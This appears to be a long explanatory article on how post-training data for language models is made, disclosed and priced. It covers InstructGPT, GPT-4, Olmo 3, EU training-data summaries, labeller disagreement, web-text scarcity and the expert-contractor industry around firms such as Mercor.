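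OpenAI also acknowledged that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the labeller knows, a problem that Gekhman and colleagues later tested. It did not say how many labellers, conversations or rankings it used. OpenAI also used the launch to collect more information, by making the chatbot free and encouraging users to report bad answers through the interface.

### GPT-4

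According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on public data, such as internet text, and on data licensed from other companies, then fine-tuned it with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power used, the training method and how it built the datasets, citing competition and safety. It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

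According to the report, OpenAI also included part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data, so GPT-4 is another model whose pretraining data was not purely web text. The report's credits list a human data lead, two human data product managers and a researcher responsible for synthetic data. OpenAI was evidently organising human data on a considerable scale and already using some AI-written data, but the job titles don't show how much of each it used.

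OpenAI did publish a test of whether people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. The test used 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's service for developers, with one answer from each model. Labellers judged which answer the user would have wanted, without knowing which model had written it, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 per cent of the prompts. OpenAI had removed sensitive and disallowed requests, along with very short or common ones, so the figure doesn't cover those.

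This result can't show what GPT-4's post-training data contributed, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in their pretraining. A better base model could account for much of the 70.2 per cent. By contrast, InstructGPT and GPT-3 started from the same pretrained models, so the difference between them came from the added training.

### OpenAI's newest models and the EU's disclosure rule

OpenAI's general statement on how it develops its models, last updated in April 2025, lists three sources: public information on the internet, information from partners, and information that "users, human trainers, and researchers provide or generate". Post-training data would mostly belong to the third group, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of it there is.

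Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content when they release a model in the EU. For models released before then, such as GPT-4, they have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including post-training, with separate sections for user data, synthetic data and other sources, such as datasets that people were hired to label. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

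OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the rule took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the accompanying description of training data as very brief and far less detailed than the template requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began.

For a newer model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names several sources that bear on post-training:

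- conversations and other interactions from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs
- synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6
- synthetic data from specialised models, some of them built by other companies, for areas where suitable data is scarce
- data made by OpenAI and its suppliers, including examples of real office work created with experienced professionals

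The specialised models may write examples of following instructions, reasoning, programming and safe behaviour, among other things. Some of the training data was collected as late as August 2026, less than a month before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI doesn't say how much data came from any of these sources. Its only figure for text is a ticked box for "more than 10 trillion tokens", which covers pretraining and post-training together.

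The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has graded such summaries. When enforcement began, it found 39 and thought about 20 more were missing. In the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the typical grade is C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab had trouble finding OpenAI's summaries, which were on a general help page. It found one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab has since found 80 summaries from all developers, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

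The template does not allow some of this vagueness. Developers are supposed to name the websites they collected the most material from, for example, but OpenAI listed only types of site for GPT-6 Astra, such as patent archives and government portals. However, the European Commission deliberately does not require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets, so a fully compliant summary could still omit how many demonstrations a model learned from. A developer that had already passed 10 trillion tokens could use ten times Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data and still tick the same box.

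### Olmo 3

With Olmo 3, outsiders can inspect the examples themselves. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, in versions that reason before answering and versions that answer directly. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model learned from 2,268,468 demonstrations, then from 200,000 preference pairs, and then by reinforcement learning on 104,869 prompts. Grouped by subject, the data looks like this:

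| Subject | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 857,566 | 19,370 | 30,186 |
| Programming | 669,354 | 23,384 | 23,110 |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 358,915 | 22,851 | 30,186 |
| Science | 99,269 | 21,276 | – |
| Other languages | 98,597 | 4,078 | – |
| General chat | 89,854 | 42,463 | 21,387 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 11,881 | – |
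| Other and mixed | 5,271 | 54,697 | – |

Maths and programming make up two-thirds of Olmo's demonstrations, while general chat makes up 4 per cent. Writing and brainstorming accounted for more than half of the InstructGPT customers' prompts. The mix differs partly because Olmo's developers were training a model to reason. It is also easy to produce demonstrations in bulk for subjects with checkable answers, because a program can discard many of the wrong ones.

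The totals include a lot of repetition. The largest maths collection contributes 752,997 demonstrations, but each problem appears about sixteen times with different solutions, so there are probably around 47,000 distinct problems. Some programming prompts also have up to sixteen answers.

The team took most of the prompts from earlier open collections. For general chat, 83,054 came from WildChat, a record of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and 6,800 from OpenAssistant volunteers. Many of the instructions with checkable constraints are synthetic. The team generated 223,123 of these examples from descriptions of invented people, which helps vary the requests. The preference data also includes 19,660 prompts from the 2021 FLAN collection.

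Real users' prompts needed a lot of cleaning. The team removed requests for images, which the model can't produce, and reduced the number of plain greetings. Role-play was a particular problem in the chat data for reinforcement learning. In an intermediate set of 57,819 examples, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, so the team limited each character to ten.

AI models wrote the answers in the demonstrations. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote most of the answers for maths, programming and checkable instructions, and DeepSeek's R1 wrote those for chat and safety. The OpenAssistant volunteers had written replies as well as prompts, but the team kept only the prompts and had R1 answer them. The team then removed answers that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. The filters were needed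 because a model trained to imitate another model's answers can pick up its identity and opinions along with its skills.

For the preference pairs, one Qwen model generated every chosen answer and a much smaller one generated every rejected answer, so nobody had to compare the answers.

The reinforcement learning data provides prompts and ways to score the model's answers, rather than answers to imitate. For about 80 per cent of the prompts, a program checks the result. For the chat prompts, the same Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers, with its reasoning switched off, gives a score between 0 and 1, sometimes guided by a reference answer. The automatic checks are also partly synthetic. For several programming collections, models rewrote the problems and wrote both the solutions and the tests. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80 per cent of the tests, and deleted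 the tests that the solution failed.

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model attempted each problem eight times. The team dropped any problem that the model solved more than five times, because the model would have learned little from it.

Ettinger and colleagues chose their mix of demonstrations by experiment. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added as many as 100,000 from one other source at a time. Adding the instructions based on invented people raised the score on a test of following checkable instructions from 35.7 to 70.4 and left the maths score almost unchanged. Adding the prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant raised the score on a chat test from 19.0 to 38.5. Almost every source helped on at least one test, so they included some of each.

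Other researchers can now reuse this data. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 base models on the demonstrations and preference pairs for the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly. They varied two DPO settings, the size of each training step and how strongly the model is kept close to its starting point. With the best settings, a 4-billion-parameter model would beat its own SFT version in an estimated 73 per cent of comparisons, but with the worst it did worse than the SFT version. The same preference pairs can therefore improve a model or damage it depending on the settings, so knowing the data is not enough to reproduce the result.

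Olmo 3's training data is also an uncertain guide to OpenAI's. Olmo's developers could train it to imitate the answers of existing reasoning models, and they had no product with hundreds of millions of users to supply prompts. OpenAI draws on its own users and pays professionals to create examples. Both developers rely on synthetic data, but outsiders can measure how much only for Olmo.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | ChatGPT at launch (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Olmo 3, 7B reasoning model (2025) |
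|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2,268,468 |
| Who wrote their prompts | Labellers (89%) and customers (11%) | Labellers, plus the InstructGPT prompts | Undisclosed | Chatbot users, volunteers, AI models and earlier collections |
| Who wrote their answers | Labellers | Labellers, with suggestions from a model | Undisclosed | AI models |
| Preference data | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | Rankings, number undisclosed | Amount undisclosed | 200,000 pairs |
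| Who decided which answer was better | Labellers | Labellers | Labellers | Nobody: the larger model's answer always counted as better |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 31,144 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 104,869 |
| Source of the reward | Reward model | Reward model | Reward model and GPT-4 applying written rules | Automatic checks and an AI judge |

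## Why is this data harder to obtain than web text?

InstructGPT learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, with answers written by people. Olmo 3 learned from more than two million, but AI models wrote the answers. Human-written demonstrations and human judgments have stayed scarce while pretraining sets have grown to trillions of tokens. There are several obstacles to collecting them, and some get worse as models improve.

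### Data that nobody makes by accident

People write web pages to sell shoes, report football results or argue about politics, and a developer who wants the text only has to collect it. Collecting it is largely free, because Common Crawl has copied web pages for years and lets anyone download the copies.

A demonstration needs a plainly stated request and a good answer to it. OpenAI needed such requests to train InstructGPT, but its own records contained few of them when the work began. Few people give instructions to a model that doesn't follow them, so GPT-3's customers wrote openings for it to continue instead. Ouyang and colleagues give realistic examples, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and an essay outline on John von Neumann that stops partway through the first section.

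OpenAI's labellers solved this circular problem by writing the first prompts themselves. When they based prompts on customers' applications for access, a separate labeller first rewrote the applications as general tasks to protect the applicants' privacy.

The web contains some text that resembles post-training data. Members of Stack Exchange vote on one another's answers, and Reddit users sometimes summarise their own posts. Researchers have also built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of comparisons from Reddit discussions. But people write and vote on these sites for their own purposes, so a joke can win the most votes, and hardly anyone asks a public forum to tidy up a private email. Developers therefore have to filter such sources heavily, as LIMA did with Stack Exchange, and find examples of everyday requests elsewhere.

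### The difference in scale

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and had more web text than it used. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, the company filtered 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3 per cent. Training used less than half of the filtered text.

By contrast, the labellers' answers for InstructGPT come to only about 550,000 tokens:

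| Source of the prompt | Demonstrations | Average answer, in tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 11,295 | 38 | 429,210 |
| Customers | 1,430 | 88 | 125,840 |
| Both | 12,725 | 44 | 555,050 |

The averages include some answers that OpenAI kept for validation, so the totals are approximate. The ratio between the two stages is

$$\frac{300{,}000{,}000{,}000}{555{,}050} \approx 540{,}000$$

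For each token that labellers wrote in InstructGPT's demonstrations, GPT-3 had already trained on about 540,000 tokens of other text. Including the prompts, which were much longer than the answers, brings the InstructGPT total to about 5.7 million tokens and lowers the ratio to about 52,000, although many of the prompts reuse the same instructions and examples. Both ratios count each demonstration once, though OpenAI trained on the demonstrations 16 times.

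GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Having people write that much to order would be close to impossible. At 1,000 words an hour, it would take 225 million hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 110,000 people. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 50 times as much text as GPT-3. Developers need far less demonstration text than that, since a few thousand good examples can already change a model's behaviour a great deal. But they can't download more human-written demonstrations the way they downloaded more pretraining text.

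### Judges who disagree

Comparisons are quicker to make than demonstrations, but labellers often disagree about them. Two labellers usually agree on 60 to 80 per cent of comparisons, and they would agree on half if they chose at random.

To see what this does to the amount of data needed, suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each labeller independently picks it with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a$ is

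$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 2p-1 = \sqrt{2a-1}$$

The quantity $2p-1$ is the margin by which right verdicts outnumber wrong ones. A reward model has to detect tendencies in the verdicts, such as a preference for answers that admit uncertainty, and errors shrink every such tendency by this factor. A tendency half as strong takes about four times as many labels to detect. Compared with perfect judges, the number of labels needed therefore grows by roughly

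$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

The table applies this to five published agreement rates. The last two come from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), in which two of the researchers judged the same pairs of answers.

| Who judged | Agreement | Implied chance that a verdict is right | Labels needed, compared with perfect judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers | 72.6% | 84% | 2.2 times |
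| InstructGPT's second group of labellers | 77.3% | 87% | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 75% | 3.8 times |
| Two researchers, on helpfulness | 80% | 89% | 1.7 times |
| Two researchers, on summaries | 60% | 72% | 5 times |

A developer could instead ask several people about each pair and take the majority verdict. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the majority verdict would need five labellers at the agreement rate of InstructGPT's training group and nine at Anthropic's rate. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most of its comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that more labels per comparison would have helped them find where people disagree.

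The calculation treats all disagreement as error, which is too simple. Agreement would also be 63 per cent if people were unanimous about 26 per cent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, and more votes would then resolve few of the disagreements. Labellers may also want different things from an answer, in which case collecting more labels cannot make one choice correct.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, since the researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Screening doesn't guarantee agreement. InstructGPT's training labellers had passed a test that included agreement with the researchers, yet they agreed with one another less often than the second group, which had taken no test. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues chose workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model,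 expecting them to be good judges too, and measured agreement only afterwards.

Either 2026 figure could easily be wrong by ten points, because the two researchers judged only 50 pairs for each task. But Banerjee and colleagues also found that whole datasets differ in quality. Models trained on one widely used set of human preferences did much worse than models trained on another, and removing duplicates and narrowing the range of subjects did not close the gap.

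Developers can reduce disagreement by asking narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.7 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety when they judged the two separately. By the formula above, going from 61.7 to 69.0 per cent reduces the number of labels needed by almost 40 per cent, although each pair now needs two judgments.

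*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, raised agreement in quality checks from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent over two months by having its researchers work closely with the labellers. At first the two groups disagreed about whether a wrong answer could count as harmless, and about how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers replaced their simple criteria and discussed the labellers' questions almost every day.

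That improvement took a lot of the researchers' time, and it has a limitation. If researchers decide how an assistant should discuss gun control and train labellers to apply that decision, the labels will agree, but they will reflect the researchers' view. This is appropriate for a safety rule but less useful when the developer wants to learn what people prefer.

### Answers that are harder to judge

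Almost anyone could choose between two explanations of the moon landing written for a six-year-old, but far fewer people can judge a legal argument or a proof. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labellers to skip answers they lacked the expertise to evaluate. This avoids some bad labels, but it also leaves the least data on the subjects where users may most need a reliable answer.

Length causes a similar problem. A labeller can read a Reddit post and two summaries of it in a few minutes. The same person would need about six hours to read a 90,000-word novel at 250 words a minute before judging two summaries of it. Ouyang and colleagues mention book summaries as a task that people find hard to evaluate directly, even though it requires no specialist knowledge.

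Better models also produce answers that are closer in quality. In the earlier example of the Bradley–Terry formula, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gave the better answer a 69 per cent chance of being chosen. If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, that chance falls to 55 per cent, and identifying the better answer with the same confidence takes about 15 times as many judgments. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Both are competent, and a labeller might reasonably choose between them at random.

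A person who can judge an answer may be unable to improve it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which writers compared passages without knowing which came from a model. They preferred the prose of models fine-tuned on high-quality books to that of expert human writers. Training such a model to imitate an ordinary labeller's prose might well make its writing worse.

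This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the writers could still tell which passage they liked, and fiction has no correct answer for them to miss. It is more relevant to demonstrations, because a demonstration is useful only if it is better in some respect than what the model would have written. Comparisons stay useful for longer as models improve, since people can often recognise a better answer that they could not have written. But comparisons also become less useful when the better answer is right for reasons the labeller can't follow.

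### Judgments that go out of date

A web page about the French Revolution is as useful for training next year's model as this year's. The usefulness of a comparison depends more on which model wrote the answers. Suppose an early assistant often ignores requests to keep its answer under 100 words. Thousands of comparisons would teach the reward model to penalise long answers to such requests. Once the assistant always obeys the limit, that lesson no longer helps rank its answers. The reward model then has to rely on finer differences, which the old comparisons may barely cover.

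Developers therefore keep collecting comparisons of their latest model's answers, as Anthropic did each week.

Developers' practices are better documented than how quickly comparisons lose their value. Anthropic's assistant improved with fresh data, but Bai and colleagues caution that the workers probably improved during the project too, so the newer answers may not be the only cause. Old comparisons also keep some value. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models trained only on demonstrations, rather than from the RLHF models whose behaviour they helped to shape, yet the result was far better than GPT-3.

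Judgments can also become outdated when the developer changes its criteria. OpenAI revised its instructions to labellers throughout the InstructGPT project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A comparison that favoured a useful but dangerous answer under the first instructions would be wrong under the second.

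People's preferences also change over time, which Lambert identifies as a problem when developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. These difficulties affect demonstrations and maths problems with known answers less, although a demonstration loses its value once the model can write a better one.

### Data that stays inside companies

Anyone can train on Common Crawl, but companies rarely share their human post-training data. Lambert calls collecting and processing this data the most opaque part of modern post-training. Even a company that wanted to publish its data might be unable to, because contracts with suppliers often restrict developers from releasing what they have bought.

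Developers usually keep their instructions to labellers secret too. These can run to many pages and determine, for example, whether a cautious answer should be rated above a more useful one. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy, which is still available. Without the instructions, outsiders who obtained the comparisons would not know what the labellers were trying to reward. Outsiders also can't check whether the labels follow the published rules for a model's behaviour, or whether the finished model follows the labels.

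Some human comparison data is public. Lambert considers the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA the best examples released with an account of how they were collected. But a model that is free to download doesn't necessarily come with its data. Some developers release only the trained parameters, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) finds few models released with their data, code and training records.

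Secrecy makes this data scarce for outsiders, though not for the company that owns it. A new developer can't build on what its rivals have already collected, so several companies may be paying for very similar work.

### Do chatbot users supply all the data developers need?

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and 24 per cent use them every day, according to the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026). Every conversation contains at least one real request, so the shortage of prompts that OpenAI faced at the start of InstructGPT is over. Researchers without their own product can use public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each contain about a million conversations.

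A chatbot wrote the answers in these conversations. If a developer trains a model on its own unfiltered answers, the model mostly learns to do what it already does. This is one reason to keep the users' prompts but have a stronger model write new answers, as Olmo 3's developers did.

Users do sometimes judge an answer, and they have an advantage over labellers because they know what they meant to ask. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers had to infer what users meant from the prompt and could get it wrong. A programmer who runs the suggested code also learns whether it works.

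People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together can tell whether the reply is clear and polite, but usually not whether it is correct. When ChatGPT asks users to choose between two answers, the answers can be so similar that the choice is weak evidence of quality. Lambert gives one such pair as an example of how noisy this data is.

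A product's users also aren't a fair sample of everyone the model might serve. For most of the InstructGPT project, customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so the earliest prompts reflected the interests of people close to the company. ChatGPT's users are far more varied, but those who choose to vote on its responses may not represent the rest.

Consent and privacy limit the data further. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used customers' prompts only from the Playground. It left out requests from customers' finished products, where its models were in everyday use, because informed consent was harder to obtain for those requests.

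Companies now rely mainly on settings that let users choose whether their data is used for training, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it could train on users' chats unless they opted out. Google's Gemini app also let users opt out in 2025. All three companies excluded business customers' data by default that year, including much of the professional work that ordinary labellers find hardest to imitate or judge.

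Chatbot users supply many of the prompts needed for training, but they help less with providing good answers. Their judgments of answers are most useful where an ordinary person can tell good from bad. Each company has access mainly to its own users' conversations, so the largest collections are no easier for outsiders to obtain than other human data.

### Is web text running out too?

The contrast with web text would matter less if that text were about to run out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text more than once. The paper gives an 80 per cent chance that developers will be using the whole stock at some point between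 2026 and 2032.

The date when developers exhaust the stock of text depends on how they build their models. They can train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used five times the training-efficient amount of text per parameter, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times that amount.

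Forecasts like this have predicted dates that were too early before. In 2022, the same project predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than collections of books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss. Both findings increased the amount of training developers could get from existing text.

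Developers have also found text that earlier collections missed. *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that a Hugging Face team had effectively exhausted Common Crawl's ordinary web pages by the start of 2025. The team then extracted 3 trillion tokens from PDFs in the same archive, a large dataset but only 1 per cent of the estimated stock.

Demand has been growing much faster than such discoveries could match. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that the datasets used for language models grow 3.7-fold each year. At that rate, a developer using 50 trillion tokens would pass 300 trillion in less than a year and a half. Even a true stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about 11 months longer. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) treats the supply of human-written text as the main limit on pretraining, and no longer computing power. The Living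 Library reports that the 2026 AI Index warns of "peak data", the point at which good human-written text is effectively exhausted.

The web continues to grow, but people write a shrinking share of it, so the supply of human writing no longer grows in proportion. In the Pew study, 10 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share appears to be higher among new pages. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) puts it at about one in three. Such figures depend on software that looks for typical AI phrasing and can misclassify a page. A page written with AI may also still be useful for training.

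Developers may therefore be approaching the limits of both kinds of data. The limit on web text is the amount people have published, which is about 540 million times as much text as InstructGPT's labellers wrote, and developers are close to using all of it. Human post-training data has no fixed stock. Its supply depends on how much suitable work people do and how well others can check it, and a shortage of web text would give developers more reason to pay for that work. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

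## Who makes the data, and what does it cost?

About 40 labellers produced InstructGPT's training data. By July 2026, the San Francisco company Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day to train AI models, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), which cites The New York Times for the figure. Many of these contractors are lawyers, doctors, scientists or writers, and AI developers want them to define good work in their fields.

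### From general labellers to professionals

For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for careful readers rather than specialists. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had also used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label passages describing sexual abuse and violence so that it could train a filter to detect such text. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that its fee also had to cover costs such as infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Workers told TIME that the material had caused them lasting distress, and Sama ended the contracts months early.

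For a 2026 article, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who make training data. He describes a growing worry in the industry, from about the start of 2025, that models trained on general labellers' ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception because software can test code. For other subjects, developers began paying professionals to write down what a good result looks like.

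Mercor has recently advertised for a physicist who specialises in general relativity and a doctor who knows Rwanda's primary care system. Dzieza found listings for chefs, private investigators and experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Cuts to American research funding and a weak entry-level job market have pushed some of those graduates towards the work, according to Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, a summary of a July 2025 Bloomberg report.

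General labelling hasn't disappeared. In late 2025, around 5,000 people were tagging the contents of Instagram videos on a single Mercor project for Meta.

### One task, from prompt to review

One of Dzieza's interviewees, under the pseudonym Katya, had moved from journalism into content marketing, where AI then took over much of the work. On her first Mercor project, hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours. Managers referred to the company that would receive the data only as "the client". In an invented version of such a task, a copywriter would go through these steps:

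1. She writes a prompt that a real user might send. It asks for a description of a travel cup in at most 120 words and includes the manufacturer's notes: the cup holds 350 ml, needs washing by hand and leaks if it tips over.
2. She gives the prompt to the client's model. The answer reads well but calls the cup leakproof, as advertisements for travel cups often do. If the model had made no mistake, she might have had to find a harder prompt, because some clients pay only for tasks that their model fails.
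3. She writes the ideal answer, known as the golden output. It gives the capacity and the washing instructions, and recommends the cup for a desk rather than a bag.
4. She writes the rubric and gives each criterion a number of points.
5. She passes everything to a reviewer, who tries the rubric on both answers.

The finished rubric could look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Ideal answer | Model's answer |
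|---|---|---|---|
| States that the cup holds 350 ml | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the buyer to wash it by hand | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not call the cup leakproof | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Makes no other claim that the notes don't support | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stays within 120 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 8 |

The reviewer checks the rubric for faults as well as the answer. If the fourth criterion had read "makes no claim that the notes don't support", the answer would have lost points twice for the word "leakproof", and the reviewer would have sent the rubric back. Once the reviewer approves the work, the developer can use the golden output as a demonstration and the rubric to score new attempts. Some projects also ask for a reasoning trace, in which the worker explains every step towards the answer in the style of a model's own reasoning.

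Building training environments takes more people. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants or lawyers role-plays a company, with its own email accounts, calendars and chat apps. One team played a fictional mining firm deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team produces a hundred or more documents, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team then uses these documents to set tasks that the model can't do, and writes the golden outputs and rubrics.

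### Prices

Comparisons are the cheapest human data. In *The state of post-training in 2025*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert put the price at about $5 to $20 each in early 2025. He describes a typical contract as worth about $500,000, which would buy 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons at those prices. But the buyer and supplier are still working out what they want when the first batches arrive, and Lambert says the buyer throws away much of that early work. A buyer that discarded a third of its comparisons would in effect pay 50% more for each one it kept.

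Small developers may struggle to get a contract at all, because suppliers have limited capacity and prefer well-known customers with large budgets. A buyer also needs a working training process to use the data.

Lambert also estimated the full cost of post-training three generations of Meta's Llama models, mainly from the size of the teams and the data they bought:

| Model | Released | Estimated cost of post-training | What it covered |
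|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Early 2023 | Far below $1 million | SFT only |
| Llama 2 | Mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million comparisons, SFT, RLHF and safety work |
| Llama 3.1 | Mid-2024 | More than $50 million | A similar amount of preference data, larger models and a team of about 200 |

At $5 to $20 each, 1.4 million comparisons would cost between $7 million and $28 million, so human judgments could account for most of the Llama 2 figure. But both numbers are one expert's estimates, and Meta has not confirmed them. Salaries and computing are expensive too. Lambert thinks Tülu 3, which he helped build, cost more than $1 million even though the team bought no human data.

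Hourly pay varies enormously with expertise. The figures below come from Dzieza's interviews, the July 2025 summary, and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a November 2025 Bloomberg report.

| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling disturbing text in Kenya for Sama | $1.32–2, after tax | 2021–22 | TIME |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Mercor | $21, later $16 | November 2025 | Dzieza |
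| Copywriting for Mercor | From $45 | By early 2026 | Dzieza |
| Training models in a graduate's own field, various companies | $30–160 | July 2025 | Slashdot |
| Mercor contracts for roles such as medical secretary or film director | $20–185 | November 2025 | Slashdot |
| Advice from start-up chief executives and venture capitalists for Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | November 2025 | Slashdot |

Most of these are advertised rates, and people can earn much less in a week than the rates suggest. Mercor's $4 million a day, divided among 30,000 contractors, is about $133 each, or three hours of work at the copywriters' rate. The average would be higher among those who had work on a given day.

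Training environments have no comparable public price. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years and was already supplying frontier laboratories. It raised $43 million in March 2026, and Mercor bought it in July for an undisclosed sum. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had invested his own money in the March round and told Fortune that he did so mainly with a purchase in mind. He argues that models can now learn almost any task that people can define and score, so the shortage is of environments to train them in.

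### Few suppliers and fewer customers

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models (the large general models behind assistants), according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that by the end of October customers were spending at an annual rate of $3 billion.

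These are gross figures, and about two-thirds of the money goes to the contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. At that share, contractors received around $410 million in the first half of the year, and the copywriter's rubric, at four hours and $45 an hour, would cost the client about $270. A comparison would cost at most $20.

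Mercor forecasts that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, will reach 46 per cent in 2027, up from about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Contractors would then receive at most 54 per cent of revenue. Mercor could reach that margin by selling more software, such as Deeptune's environments, or by paying contractors less for the same work.

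In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Part of the money was used to buy shares from employees. Foody also says more than five million experts belong to Mercor's network. If about 30,000 of them work at any one time, fewer than 1% have a project.

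Mercor has several large rivals. Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI in 2025, partly to hire its chief executive. The deal gave Meta's competitors a reason to take confidential projects elsewhere. Surge AI had outgrown Scale without outside investment by July 2025, when The Information reported that it was in talks to sell shares at a $15 billion valuation. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts Surge's 2025 valuation at $25 billion. Handshake, a careers network for students that also supplies AI trainers, said its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in April 2026, up from $550 million in January.

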